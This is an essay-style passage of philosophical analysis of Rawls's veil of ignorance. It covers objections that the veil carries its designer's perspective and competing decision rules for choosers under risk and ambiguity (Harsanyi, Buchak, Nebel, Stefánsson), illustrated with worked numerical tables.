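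Finally, a conception of justice should be stable, meaning that people who grow up under it come to support it. Rawls argues that a society needs to settle the basic liberties once and for all. If every shift in the balance of interests could reopen the question of who may vote or worship, each group would have reason to distrust the others.

He compares this to a company that sells doughnut franchises. It could negotiate separately with each shop and demand more from the successful ones, or set one fair percentage for everybody. The fixed percentage may bring in less from some shops, but their owners can work hard without worrying that the company will take the proceeds.

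These arguments rely on claims about human psychology, for which Rawls offers little experimental evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, that education could teach people to make sacrifices for the general welfare, as many have long done for their religion. Even so, a person's freedom of conscience is more secure as a right than when it depends on what benefits other people.

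### The separate case for the difference principle

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls divides his argument into two comparisons. The first compares the two principles with average utility alone, and the arguments above mainly concern this comparison. The second compares them with what Rawls calls the principle of restricted utility, which secures the same liberties and opportunities, guarantees a minimum income, and then maximises average utility. Because this principle already rules out the intolerable outcomes, the third condition for maximin no longer holds.

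Readers had often taken the difference principle to rest on an extreme aversion to uncertainty. Rawls says this would be a very weak argument, and he calls his earlier failure to explain the point a serious fault.

The case for the difference principle starts from equal shares. A chooser cannot expect more than an equal share and has no reason to accept less, but everyone can gain if higher pay for some people makes the economy more productive. Suppose two groups of the same size have these incomes, in thousands of dollars.

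| Arrangement | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate incentives | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Strong incentives | 70 | 28 | 49 |

Moving from equal shares to moderate incentives benefits both groups, but going further to strong incentives benefits the better-off group at the worse-off group's expense. The difference principle therefore selects moderate incentives. If the guaranteed minimum is 25, restricted utility permits strong incentives and will probably recommend them.

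Rawls's main reason for limiting the gains of the better off is reciprocity. The better off already benefit from talents and family backgrounds that they did nothing to deserve. Rawls lets them earn more, but only in ways that also help the less lucky. When everyone knows this rule, the worse off can see that they too benefit from the others' advantages. Restricted utility has to rely more on sympathy, which Rawls thinks is a weaker motive than returning a benefit.

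The difference principle is also easier to check than restricted utility. To apply restricted utility, citizens would have to agree on how much satisfaction each group gets from its income. They would have good reason to distrust calculations that favoured the people presenting them.

The remaining argument concerns the guaranteed minimum. Rawls had once suggested that people who set a suitable minimum might be using the difference principle without realising it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron pointed out that they could instead be aiming to meet the needs essential for a decent life, and Rawls accepted the correction. He then distinguished two ways the strains of commitment can become excessive. People may grow bitter enough to rebel, or they may withdraw from public life because they feel its principles have nothing to do with them. A decent minimum may prevent rebellion, but Rawls thinks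 preventing withdrawal takes a minimum based on reciprocity.

These considerations are weaker than the case for the liberties. Rawls says it is an extreme demand to ask the less advantaged to accept lower prospects so that others can gain more. But in the table they give up 2 so that others can gain 30, and it is hard to believe that this would make them withdraw from society. Rawls raises a more extreme case, in which a billion dollars for the better off depends on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He answers that such cases won't arise, because open opportunities and competition will keep large gaps from lasting. That is a prediction about economies, and if it is wrong, the difference principle looks much less attractive.

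Rawls concedes that the case for the difference principle is unlikely ever to be as strong as the case for the liberties and fair opportunity. He also says his primary aim would be met if the choosers preferred even restricted utility to average utility alone.

### The later restatement

Rawls came to think that *A Theory of Justice* had not made clear whether its theory was part of a complete moral philosophy. This was a problem because citizens of a free society hold many different philosophies and religions, and only oppression could make them agree on one. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he therefore presented his view as a political conception, which people with different beliefs could each support for their own reasons. He hoped that even some utilitarians would support it.

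Rawls now starts from ideas he finds in the public culture of democracies, chiefly that society is a fair system of cooperation and that citizens are free and equal. He calls the original position a "device of representation" that models what "we", the citizens of such a society, regard as fair terms for an agreement and as acceptable reasons for choosing principles. The choosers are artificial persons, and anyone can take up their position at any time by reasoning only from what the choosers are allowed to know.

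This also led Rawls, in *Justice as Fairness*, to reject as a mistake his claim in *A Theory of Justice* that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. The choosers reason about how best to serve the citizens they represent, but within moral limits that the designer has set. If libertarians still reject the result after their principles have been added to the list, he says, they must object to the set-up of the original position itself.

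## The objection that the veil carries its designer's perspective

Libertarians are not alone in objecting to the set-up of the original position. Critics of several other kinds say that it already contains somebody's view of what matters, so the principles only seem to come from a person with no view of their own. This is the perspective objection, and it has four steps:

1. A veil of ignorance gives a result only once someone has settled what the chooser knows, what they want and what they may choose from.
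2. Ignorance of one's own identity doesn't settle these things.
3. A designer who does have an identity settles them, by what seems natural or reasonable to that designer.
4. Different settings lead to different principles.

The critic concludes that the principles carry the designer's perspective.

The example of P, Q and R supports the first two steps, since the chooser was equally ignorant each time and still had three defensible answers. Rawls accepts the fourth step. He conjectures that people would choose each traditional conception of justice in some version of the choice situation, and he says that some versions lead to utilitarianism. He lists twelve features of the original position, with alternatives to each, and five of them matter most here.

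| Feature | Rawls's choice | Alternatives on his list |
|---|---|---|
| Who the choosers are | Heads of families, or family lines | Single individuals; associations such as churches |
| What they know | General facts only | Everything; some particular facts |
| What moves them | No interest in each other's interests | Some good will; perfect altruism |
| How far people will comply | Everyone complies | Some people don't |
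| What happens without agreement | Everyone pursues their own aims | A state of nature |

Rawls says the choice behind the veil can be set up in indefinitely many ways and that most of them have no moral interest, so someone has to judge which ones do. He also conjectures that each traditional conception of justice would be chosen under some version of the setup. If he is right, the fact that a chooser behind some veil would pick a principle is hardly a reason to accept it. The reason has to come from how the choice is set up, including what the choosers know and want.

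One version of the objection is that real people can't forget who they are, and another is that the imagined chooser has only the wants and knowledge a designer supplied.

### What real people can forget

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, a draft paper on whether language models could reason about justice more impartially than people, points out that a wealthy person behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. Asking them to be impartial doesn't remove their loyalties and assumptions. Suppose Ana has never been short of money, and we ask what minimum income she would want if she could be anyone. She may follow the instruction in good faith and still set the income too low, because she has only her own experience to draw on and doesn't know what a broken boiler does to a household with no savings.

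Rawls replies that his choosers are "theoretically defined individuals". Their choice is supposed to follow from their description, much as a market price in economic theory follows from assumptions about buyers and sellers. He accepts that real people's own inclinations will get in the way when they try to reason like this, but says that how well they can play the part is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the choosers to mathematicians, who ignore facts about themselves when working out a proof.

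This would be a complete answer if the argument were a proof. Rawls wanted it to become one, and spoke of a "moral geometry", but he admitted that his own reasoning fell far short of that and was "highly intuitive throughout". Real people therefore have to fill the gaps by judging, for instance, which outcomes a chooser could hardly accept. Ana's experience affects that judgement as much as it affected her minimum income.

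Other people can correct Ana, though. Rawls allows the choosers any general fact about society, including the effects of poverty. Someone who has lived without savings can tell Ana about those effects, and she can revise her figure without learning anything about who she will be. The first version of the objection is a good reason to distrust one person's report from behind the veil and to ask several people with different lives.

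### The "desired solution"

A sentence in *A Theory of Justice* seems to confirm the second version: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." Read on its own, it suggests that Rawls settled on his two principles first and then designed the choice situation to produce them.

Rawls claims less in the surrounding sentences. He goes on to say that if the choosers know particular facts about themselves, accidental advantages will bias the result, and people will get shares that reflect their power to threaten each other. In this passage he wants an agreement that doesn't reward bargaining power and that everyone can accept.

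Rawls takes an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite to show what he wants to avoid. Braithwaite had used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing at once. This gives Matthew the better threat, so Braithwaite's method awards him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then supposes that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and that Luke is a violinist. The same method would now let Matthew play as often as he likes. Rawls says that something has clearly gone wrong, and blames the starting point.

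Here he is judging a choice situation by its result. But a utilitarian could share the conviction he relies on too, that no one should get extra evenings for being harder to annoy.

Other passages support the critic more. Rawls describes the original position as "characterized so as to lead to a certain conception of justice", and he changes one of its assumptions because he dislikes what follows from it. His choosers know they all belong to the same generation, so they could agree to save nothing for later ones. Rawls says the veil "fails to secure the desired result" here. He therefore changes the choosers' motives, for example by making them heads of families who care about their descendants, and requires them to pick a principle they would wish all earlier generations to have followed.

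Rawls openly works backwards, at least in part, from the results he wants. Whether that is a fault depends on how good his reasons are for wanting them.

### Primary goods and individualistic lives

The choosers don't know what they value, so Rawls gives them a list of primary goods and has them prefer more of these to less. In 1973 Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz both argued that this list has an individualistic bias. Kis (2002) develops a similar objection in detail in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*.

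Kis argues that it is rational for the choosers to seek as many primary goods as possible only if nobody in ordinary life has a more important aim that conflicts with having more of them. If some people do have such aims, the choosers can't know whether a higher income would help or harm the person they might be, because the veil hides the information they would need. The list of primary goods therefore has to suit every way of life equally well.

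Rawls says that people who don't want more primary goods, such as income, needn't accept them. This reply works for a monk who gives his salary away, but it works less well for institutions, because nobody can decline to live in the economy around them.

Kis compares two societies that both protect basic rights. An individualist society relies on private property, markets between strangers, and associations that people freely join and leave. In a communalist society, several people have claims on the same land, relatives and neighbours owe each other help, and people belong for life to groups they were born into. Rawls thinks self-respect comes partly from equal citizenship and partly from freely chosen associations whose members appreciate what each of them does. Income will probably also grow faster with markets. The individualist society therefore does better on Rawls's measure, which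 counts both self-respect and income. Someone who thinks self-respect should rest on belonging and tradition would say this is the wrong measure.

Suppose Ana wants a farm of her own and Cleo wants to live in a village where relatives share the land. The table gives their incomes, in thousands of dollars, and a score out of ten for how well each person's life goes by their own values.

| Society | Ana's income | Cleo's income | Ana's score | Cleo's score |
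|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 50 | 40 | 9 | 3 |
| Communalist | 35 | 35 | 4 | 8 |

The designer's choice of what to measure decides which society a maximin chooser picks, even though the chooser doesn't know whether they will be Ana or Cleo. If they look at income, they pick the individualist society, where the lowest figure is 40 instead of 35. If they look at the scores, they pick the communalist society, where the lowest is 4 instead of 3.

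Kis considers several defences of primary goods, including Allen Buchanan's argument that anyone may be wrong about what makes a life good, so it is rational to keep the means of changing course, such as free speech and money. Kis replies with the example of an ascetic who gives away everything beyond what he needs to survive. If the ascetic saved some of his earnings in case he later became a hedonist, he would be acting against what he now believes. He can admit that he might be wrong without giving the opposite view an equal chance of being right.

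The example is convincing about money. For free speech, Kis has to imagine a conservative who thinks open criticism destroys traditions and who wants censorship for the public but freedom of thought for a prudent few. Rawls's list does fail to serve this view. But the conservative wants to control what other people may say, and it is far from obvious that a fair list should accommodate him.

Will Kymlicka argues in defence that communal life needs willing participants. If other people freely decline to join, the communalist has failed to persuade them and has no complaint about the rules. Kis answers that people can destroy a communal system without choosing to. Villagers who have a surplus one year may sell it, each assuming that the others will go on sharing. If enough of them sell, neighbours who are short have to borrow, their debts leave them with nothing to share later, and the system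 collapses.

A third defence, which draws on Thomas Scanlon's moral theory, is to ask which society places the heavier burden on the people it suits least. That would mean comparing Cleo's 3 with Ana's 4. Kis objects that the comparison can't be a matter of who feels more frustrated, because the dispute is over what people are right to base their self-respect on, and anyone who assigns the scores has already taken a side in that dispute.

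One could also make the veil thicker, so that the choosers know only that they want some all-purpose resource. Bruce Ackerman imagined such a resource, "manna", which can turn into anything a person desires. Kis points out that choosers who wanted only manna would give up a basic liberty whenever doing so brought them more manna. Rawls could therefore make the veil neutral in this way only by giving up the priority of liberty.

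Kis rejects the communalists' claim that their way of life is worthier, so he isn't arguing on their behalf. He makes a good case that primary goods are not neutral, but someone who agrees may still think Rawls chose the right list.

### Choosers without attachments

Sandel and MacIntyre object both to the person Rawls imagines and to what that person wants. In Neuman's summary, they think Rawls gives social attachments and communal purposes too small a part in making the chooser who they are. For many people, being a Catholic or somebody's daughter is part of what they reason with. If we hide all such ties, the chooser may become someone who stands back from every commitment and so naturally prizes the freedom to revise them.

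Rawls's description of the choosers gives this objection some support. He says that they don't regard themselves as inevitably bound to any particular set of aims, and that they give priority to their liberty to change them. A nun who regards her vows as binding for life may not recognize herself in this description. She may care more about belonging to a community that holds its members to their promises than about being free to leave.

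The people choosing behind Rawls's veil protect whatever attachments citizens turn out to have, so Rawls doesn't assume that people are selfish or lack attachments. But that doesn't explain why the choosers should care so much about being able to change their aims.

In a later essay, *Justice as Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical*, Rawls denies that his view depends on any claim about the essential nature or identity of persons. On this view, the freedom to revise one's aims is part of a person's public status as a citizen. The nun may be unable to imagine leaving her order and still agree that the law shouldn't take away her vote if she does. This is a good reply to the charge that Rawls has misunderstood what people are, but it replaces a theory of the self with a moral ideal of citizenship, which critics can also dispute.

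The reply also has a drawback. Kis argues that a theory addressed to citizens who already share democratic ideas of freedom and equality can't show whether constitutional democracy is better than its rivals. He also doubts Rawls's prediction that democratic institutions will gradually wear away the religious and philosophical views that conflict with them.

### Sex, family and race

Feminist critics such as Susan Moller Okin and Carole Pateman argued that theories about agreements between independent adults tend to neglect care, dependency, housework and power within the family. *A Theory of Justice* lists class, status, talents and aims among the things the veil hides, but not sex. Rawls also suggests treating the choosers as heads of families. Family members can have different interests, and if the head chooses for all of them, nobody has to ask how they divide paid and unpaid work. The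 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that the book set aside questions about disability and justice in the family for simplicity.

Okin responded that the veil should also hide the choosers' sex and their position in a family. This changes which rules they would accept. For example, a chooser who expects to be the main earner has little reason to object to a rule that lets divorcing spouses each keep whatever they earned, but one who might turn out to be the spouse who stayed at home with the children has a strong reason to object.

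Rawls's own reasoning supports hiding sex behind the veil. He hides class because nobody chooses the class they are born into, and the same is true of sex. He also says that choosers who are all in the same position would reject racial and sexual discrimination, because discrimination only appeals to people who expect to benefit from it. Okin showed that his original set-up didn't apply this reasoning to the household. Current accounts of the original position, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include gender among the facts the veil hides.

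Charles Mills argued that the real social contract has often been a racial one, in which white people agreed to dominate others, and that a theory which begins with free and equal citizens may not recognise institutions that grew out of slavery and conquest. Rawls is open to this criticism because his choosers don't know their own society's history and assume that everyone will comply with the principles. In a society where everyone complies, nobody seizes land or enslaves people, so the choosers have no reason to ask what the society owes to the descendants of victims.

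Neuman adds that when we tell people to forget their race, we may also be telling them to forget what racism has done to them. The veil doesn't require this, since choosers who don't know their own race can still know how racism works. A designer who wants to consider past injustice can also take the other option in Rawls's table, under which some people don't comply, and tell the choosers that one group is poorer because another group robbed it. Choosers who might belong to the poorer group would then have reason to want some form of repair.

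Iris Marion Young's objection is harder to meet by changing one feature of the veil. She argued that ideals of impartiality can suppress the differences between people and allow a dominant group to present its own standpoint as universal. A designer can correct an omission only after noticing it, and omissions tend to seem natural to the people who make them. This is a strong argument for letting people with different experiences examine and change the design. But it does not show that the choosers would have any reason to favour their own group once the design is settled.

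### Dependence and bias

The conclusion that a result "carries the designer's perspective" may mean only that the result depends on judgements the designer made. That is true, but every argument depends on premises that somebody chose. It may also mean, more seriously, that the settings favour certain people or values without good reason, but the four steps don't establish this.

Neuman makes the related point that "bias" always presupposes a standard. If Rawls's primary goods are biased against communal life, some fairer measure must give communal life more weight. The critic has to defend that measure, and the critic has a perspective too. If having a perspective were enough to discredit a conclusion, it would also discredit the objection.

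A critic can succeed by showing that a particular design choice harms someone and is poorly justified. Okin does this by showing that making the choosers heads of families disadvantages the people who depend on them, and that Rawls didn't need this assumption to secure concern for later generations. Kis shows only that another measure would suit some lives better.

The third step still has some force. People from different backgrounds who accept Euclid's axioms agree on what follows from them, but people disagree about the settings of a veil, and their disagreements often reflect how they grew up. If a designer would have found a different setting natural after a different childhood, the fact that this one seems natural is weak evidence that it is right. The designer then needs a reason that someone with another background could assess.

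Part of the dispute comes from confusing impartiality between persons with neutrality between values. A rule is impartial between persons if it gives the same result when people swap places. If Ana and Cleo trade figures under P, Q or R, the sum, the product and the lowest figure all stay the same, so all three rules are impartial. They still differ on whether a large gain for one person can make up for another's loss, and no rule that decides between P and R can be neutral on that question.

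A reader's comment on a 2014 Econlib post gives a more disturbing example. Someone who does not know whether they will be strong or weak might still prefer a world in which might makes right. That preference would be impartial between persons, since it would not favour the chooser. The veil removes reasons that depend on a person's own position, but a chooser who keeps their values can still act on ugly values.

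The post argues that we have to decide which circumstances are morally objectionable before we can hide them. It concludes that the veil is useless for breaking moral deadlocks, because it can't bring together an egalitarian who objects to inequality and a libertarian who objects to forced equality. This is right when people sincerely hold different values. But the veil does help when people's principles follow their interests, as in Rawls's example of a man who thinks welfare taxes are unjust because he is rich, and who would probably think the opposite if he were poor.

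### Whether reflective equilibrium answers the charge

Rawls defends his settings by what he calls reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. He describes the search for the best version of the original position as working from both ends:

1. Start with weak conditions that most people accept, such as that nobody should be able to tailor principles to their own case.
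2. See whether these conditions lead to definite principles. If they don't, look for further conditions that are equally reasonable.
3. Compare the principles with the judgements we are surest of, for instance that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust.
4. Where they conflict, change either the conditions or the judgement, and repeat.

None of this relies on self-evident truths. Rawls treats even the firmest judgements as provisional, and he says the equilibrium may not last because new cases can upset it. He also says he hasn't worked through the whole process himself.

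The method answers the complaint that the settings are arbitrary, since each setting comes with reasons that anyone can examine. But using it also means accepting much of what the critic says, because the device then only organises convictions that people already have. If a designer adjusts the settings until the choosers reject religious intolerance, their rejection is no further evidence against it.

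People can still learn something by working out where those convictions lead. Rawls is confident about intolerance but much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, and he hopes that the reasons behind the first judgement will help with the second. Suppose Ben thinks that being born into a minority religion should not reduce a person's rights, because nobody chooses their birth. We can ask him whether being born poor should reduce a person's prospects. He has to accept some limit on inherited advantage, find a relevant difference between the two cases, or give up his original reason. He didn't know that his own convictions committed him to this choice. Okin asked Rawls much the same kind of question about sex.

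Reflective equilibrium is less helpful when people start from different convictions. A libertarian such as Nozick will reject a veil that hides who owns what, and may reach an equilibrium as coherent as Rawls's. The two can then identify this as the point they disagree about, but they can't use coherence to decide who is right.

The judgements and the settings may also share a blind spot, in which case their agreement is no check on either. Rawls tries to rely on judgements people make carefully and without too much attention to their own interests. This filters out selfishness better than it filters out assumptions that nearly everyone in a society shares. The idea of choosers as heads of families survived Rawls's own reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he offered a different way to provide for future generations in the revised edition because Jane English and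 others had criticised that idea.

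## How a chooser who could be anyone should treat risk

A designer who has settled what the chooser knows and wants must also decide how the chooser treats the risk of ending up badly off. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that Rawls had decided this wrongly. In his best-known example, a New Yorker has two job offers. One job is dull and badly paid but nearby. The other is interesting and well paid but in Chicago, and accepting it means taking a flight that might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each choice, and dying is worse than being bored at work, so someone who follows maximin takes the dull job.

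Suppose the good job has a utility of 9, the dull job 4 and death 0, and the chance of a crash is only one in a million. The expected utility of going to Chicago is then 8.999991, but the maximin chooser still stays in New York. They would do so even if the chance were one in a billion, and by the same rule they could never cross a street.

Rawls can agree about the job. The traveller knows roughly how likely a crash is and cares a great deal about getting more than the dull job offers, so two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin fail. He recommends the rule only for choosing principles for a society's main institutions.

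Harsanyi also objected to what priority for the worst off would mean in practice. If a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer and only a few months to gain, the principle favours the cancer patient, which seems wrong. Rawls had answered in 1974 that his criterion applies to large institutions and not to how a doctor treats patients, but Harsanyi doubted that basic moral principles could depend on scale. Rawls's answer is partly fair, because the difference principle concerns people's lifelong shares of primary goods. But a national health service is a large institution that faces the doctor's choice thousands of times a year.

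### Equal chances or none

Rawls argues that the choice of principles should be treated differently, partly because the chooser has no probabilities to use. Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance of being each person, and in a note in his 1975 paper he offers two ways to understand this.

The principle of indifference says that if we have no more reason to expect one possibility than another, we should treat them as equally likely. The difficulty is deciding what to count as a possibility. Suppose a policy gives 20% of people a utility of 1, 50% a utility of 4, 29% a utility of 6 and 1% a utility of 7. If the chooser is equally likely to be each person, the policy has an expected utility of 4.01. If the chooser is equally likely to be in each of these four groups, it has an expected utility of 4.5. An alternative that gives everyone 4.2 is better than the policy under the first assumption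 and worse under the second, though the chooser is equally ignorant in both cases.

The obvious reason to count people rather than classes is that people, unlike classes, matter equally. This is Harsanyi's other interpretation, on which equal chances express the moral principle that we must give everyone's interests "the same a priori weight". It answers the complaint that the chooser has no evidence about the odds, since a moral weight doesn't need any. But the one third attached to being Ana then no longer measures how likely the chooser is to be her, so it is harder to see why the chooser's attitude to ordinary gambles, where probabilities do measure likelihood, should determine what happens to Ana.

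A chooser without probabilities still needs a decision rule, so withholding them isn't enough to establish Rawls's conclusion. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. If a moderately hopeful chooser weights the two equally, P scores 7.5, Q 6.5 and R 5, so the chooser picks P. To get R, the designer has to assume that the chooser is cautious as well as ignorant of the probabilities.

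### Risk-weighted utility

Most people's attitude to risk lies somewhere between considering only the average outcome and considering only the worst. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) accepts Harsanyi's assumptions that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and that different people's utilities can be compared, but denies that a rational chooser has to maximise expected utility.

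Buchak's example is an employee who could leave a dull but secure job, with a utility of 4, for a start-up that offers the same chances of 1, 4, 6 and 7 as the policy above. At the start-up, the employee gets at least 1 for certain, and has an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30% chance of gaining at least another 2, and a 1% chance of gaining a final 1. Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of 4.01, slightly more than the 4 from staying.

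Buchak allows the employee to care less about a gain that comes only in some outcomes than its probability would suggest. A risk function, r, turns the probability of getting at least a certain gain into the weight that the gain receives. If the outcomes run from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

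If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and a 30% chance a weight of 0.09. The start-up is then worth about 3.10, so the employee stays put.

With r(p) = p², the chooser values P at 1 for certain, plus 5 more with a weight of (2/3)² = 4/9, plus a further 8 with a weight of (1/3)² = 1/9, which comes to 4.11. Equivalently, the lowest of the three utilities has a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the highest 1/9. The next table shows what happens as the chooser becomes more cautious.

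| Risk function | Weights, worst to best | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 | P |
| r(p) = p² | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 4.11 | 5.22 | 5.00 | Q |
| r(p) = p³ | 19/27, 7/27, 1/27 | 2.78 | 4.70 | 5.00 | R |

The choice changes from P to Q when the exponent reaches about 1.29, and from Q to R at about 2.35, even though the facts, the utilities and the veil stay the same. Maximin is the extreme case, in which a gain that is less than certain has no weight.

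This caution differs from the square roots in the discussion of Sen. A square root makes each extra unit of welfare count for less as a person gets more of it, whatever the other outcomes are. Under Buchak's formula, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes, so it can change when another outcome changes. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Buchak defends her formula by arguing that utilities and probabilities alone don't determine how to combine outcomes into one value. She sees no special reason to prefer averaging to other methods that let a person weigh the worst possibilities against the best differently.

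### The most cautious reasonable attitude

If many attitudes to risk are rational, the veil doesn't yet determine a single rule, so Buchak asks how we choose for someone whose attitude we don't know. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm but makes a pulled muscle agonising. Ice does nothing for a spasm and slightly helps a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but Buchak thinks we should give him ice, even if most people would prefer to risk the heat.

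If we are buying ice cream for someone and don't know which flavour he likes, the fact that most people prefer chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate. Buchak thinks we should treat risk differently and adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, because nobody could then complain that we had taken too great a chance with them. That attitude need not be as cautious as maximin. Someone who never leaves home for fear of an accident may have consistent preferences, but her caution is unreasonable.

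The resulting view is relative prioritarianism. A benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off than others, but everyone's benefits count for something. Buchak thinks that people who are worse off than others have a stronger claim, but she doesn't think that inequality is bad in itself.

The step from the shoulder case to society is doubtful. If we give the acquaintance ice and he turns out to have had a spasm, the person who misses the cure is the person we were protecting. But if the chooser picks Q instead of P, Ana loses 5 so that Cleo can gain 3. Ana was never going to be Cleo, so it is odd to tell her that we were being careful on her behalf. Buchak can answer that Ana would have chosen Q herself if she hadn't known who she was or how she felt about risk. We would then have to replace Ana's attitude to risk with another, however, and the rule for choosing on someone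 else's behalf is a moral one.

Buchak also admits that there may be no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution. This matters a good deal in the table, because someone who regards r(p) = p³ as reasonable gets R.

### What the chooser has to know

Equal chances of being each person are of little use unless the chooser knows how many people are rich or poor under each principle. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that someone choosing principles for a whole society can't be expected to know this. Under average utilitarianism, for example, the size of each class depends on what it takes to attract people into jobs such as firefighting and teaching, which in turn depends on how people trade pay against leisure and how much they mind others having more. He conjectures that nobody could predict the result.

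Weithman discusses an answer that Buchak gave in 2023. Buchak supposes that general laws of human behaviour did reveal the class sizes, say 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two others. Rawls hides a person's own class because knowing it would tempt them to favour themselves, but knowing the class sizes creates no such temptation. If the sizes are morally irrelevant, Buchak argues, the chooser can know them and use a rule that ignores them.

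Weithman replies that impartiality is only one of the veil's purposes. Laws of this kind would hold only under particular cultural and economic conditions. A principle chosen because of those conditions can't be used to criticise them, even if they include employers having unfair power over workers. Rawls accepted that choosers could know much more and still be impartial, but he wanted principles that apply to people simply as free and equal.

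This objection is serious if the chooser must pick a single principle for a society based on forecasts about it. It is weaker if the chooser ranks every possible distribution, as Harsanyi's does, because that ranking doesn't depend on which distributions a particular society can achieve. Other people can find out later which ones it can. Weithman also limits his conclusion to society's basic institutions and leaves open whether Buchak's approach suits questions such as how to share scarce medical resources.

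### When everyone disagrees with the chooser

Buchak considers only policies whose results are certain. Nebel adds uncertainty about the world, such as a coin toss, and finds that the cautious chooser can then go against everyone's wishes. In the example, two people, Cat and Dan, both use the risk function r(p) = p². The chooser uses it too, and could be either person after either result of the toss. This gives four equally likely positions, with weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from worst to best.

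| Option | Cat if heads | Dan if heads | Cat if tails | Dan if tails | Chooser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32 | 32 | 56 | 24 | 30 |
| E | 24 | 32 | 56 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52 | 24 | 24 | 52 | 31 |

The chooser prefers F to E. But Cat and Dan both prefer E, because each gives a weight of 3/4 to their own worse result and 1/4 to their better one, which makes E worth 32 to each of them and F only 31.

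The chooser also prefers F to C. Suppose we judge the distribution after the coin has landed, giving 3/4 of the weight to the worse-off person. C then scores 32 and F scores 31, however the coin lands. So the chooser picks an option that is certain to produce a worse distribution by the chooser's own standard.

Both problems arise because the chooser sees only a list of four numbers. C and E contain the same numbers (24, 32, 32 and 56), so the chooser can't distinguish them, although they differ in who gets what and when. Nebel proves that the same difficulty faces other theories that use the veil and make the importance of one outcome or person depend on the others. He concludes that people who favor risk-weighted utility or priority for the worse off shouldn't argue for these views from behind a veil, but he doesn't take the proof to refute the views themselves.

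The example does not affect Buchak's original argument, because she restricts it to policies whose results are certain. But nearly all real policies have uncertain results, so her argument gives no guidance on them. An expected-utility chooser avoids both problems as long as Cat and Dan also maximise expected utility, which is an advantage of Harsanyi's view.

### Accidents of birth and life chances

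The chooser in this example treats not knowing who they are like not knowing how the coin will land. The economists Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii, Ben Polak and Zvi Safra questioned this in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2010). Only the chooser faces the imaginary lottery of being born as Ana or as Ben, whereas Ana and Ben both face the real lottery of a coin toss that decides who gets a kidney.

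Suppose Ana and Ben both need the only available kidney, and living has a utility of 1 and dying 0. We can give the kidney to Ana or toss a coin for it. Harsanyi's observer has an even chance of living in both cases and so is indifferent between the two options. Most people think the coin toss is fairer.

Grant and his co-authors show that if the observer may treat the two lotteries differently, the rest of Harsanyi's premises lead to a more general rule. In its simplest form, the rule is:

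W = (1/n) × (φ(U₁) + … + φ(Uₙ))

Here U₁ to Uₙ are people's expected utilities, and φ expresses the observer's attitude to the lottery over identities. If φ is the square root, giving the kidney to Ana has a value of 0.5 and tossing a coin has a value of about 0.71. Q also ranks above P and R under this φ, as it did in the discussion of Sen. The observer agrees with Harsanyi's utilitarianism only if she is indifferent between the two kinds of lottery.

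Keeping the lotteries apart can also lead to odd choices. Compare E in the previous table with an option D, under which Cat gets 32 and Dan 28 if the coin lands heads, and Cat gets 60 and Dan 32 if it lands tails. Whichever way it lands, the better-off person under D has at least as much as the better-off person under E, the same is true of the worse-off person, and one of the two has more under D. But Dan's expected utility is 30 under D and 32 under E, so an observer who is cautious enough about being Dan picks E.

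Nebel uses D and E to argue against a version of Buchak's view on which we first work out each person's prospects and then give more weight to the person whose prospects are worse. Suppose the result of the toss is written on the underside of a napkin. Anyone who turned the napkin over would choose D, whatever the result. A chooser who prefers E must therefore refuse to look, even though looking takes no effort.

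Nebel sees no reason for a chooser behind the veil to deal with one kind of uncertainty before the other. He seems right from the chooser's point of view, since both are uncertainty about which life they will have. The reason for separating them is that the coin really does give Ana and Ben a chance, but that reason is about fairness and has little to do with prudence.

### Unknown probabilities

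Harsanyi's chooser knows the odds exactly, while Rawls's doesn't know them at all. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers a chooser who has some idea of the odds but isn't sure of them.

One coin is known to be fair. Another has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. A person may think heads is as likely with one coin as with the other and still prefer to bet on the fair one. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson argues that it is a kind of caution about risk, because the chance of winning is one half with the fair coin but either 0 or 1 with the other. Buchak says the chooser should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. If that is right, and ambiguity aversion is reasonable, then the chooser should be averse to ambiguity.

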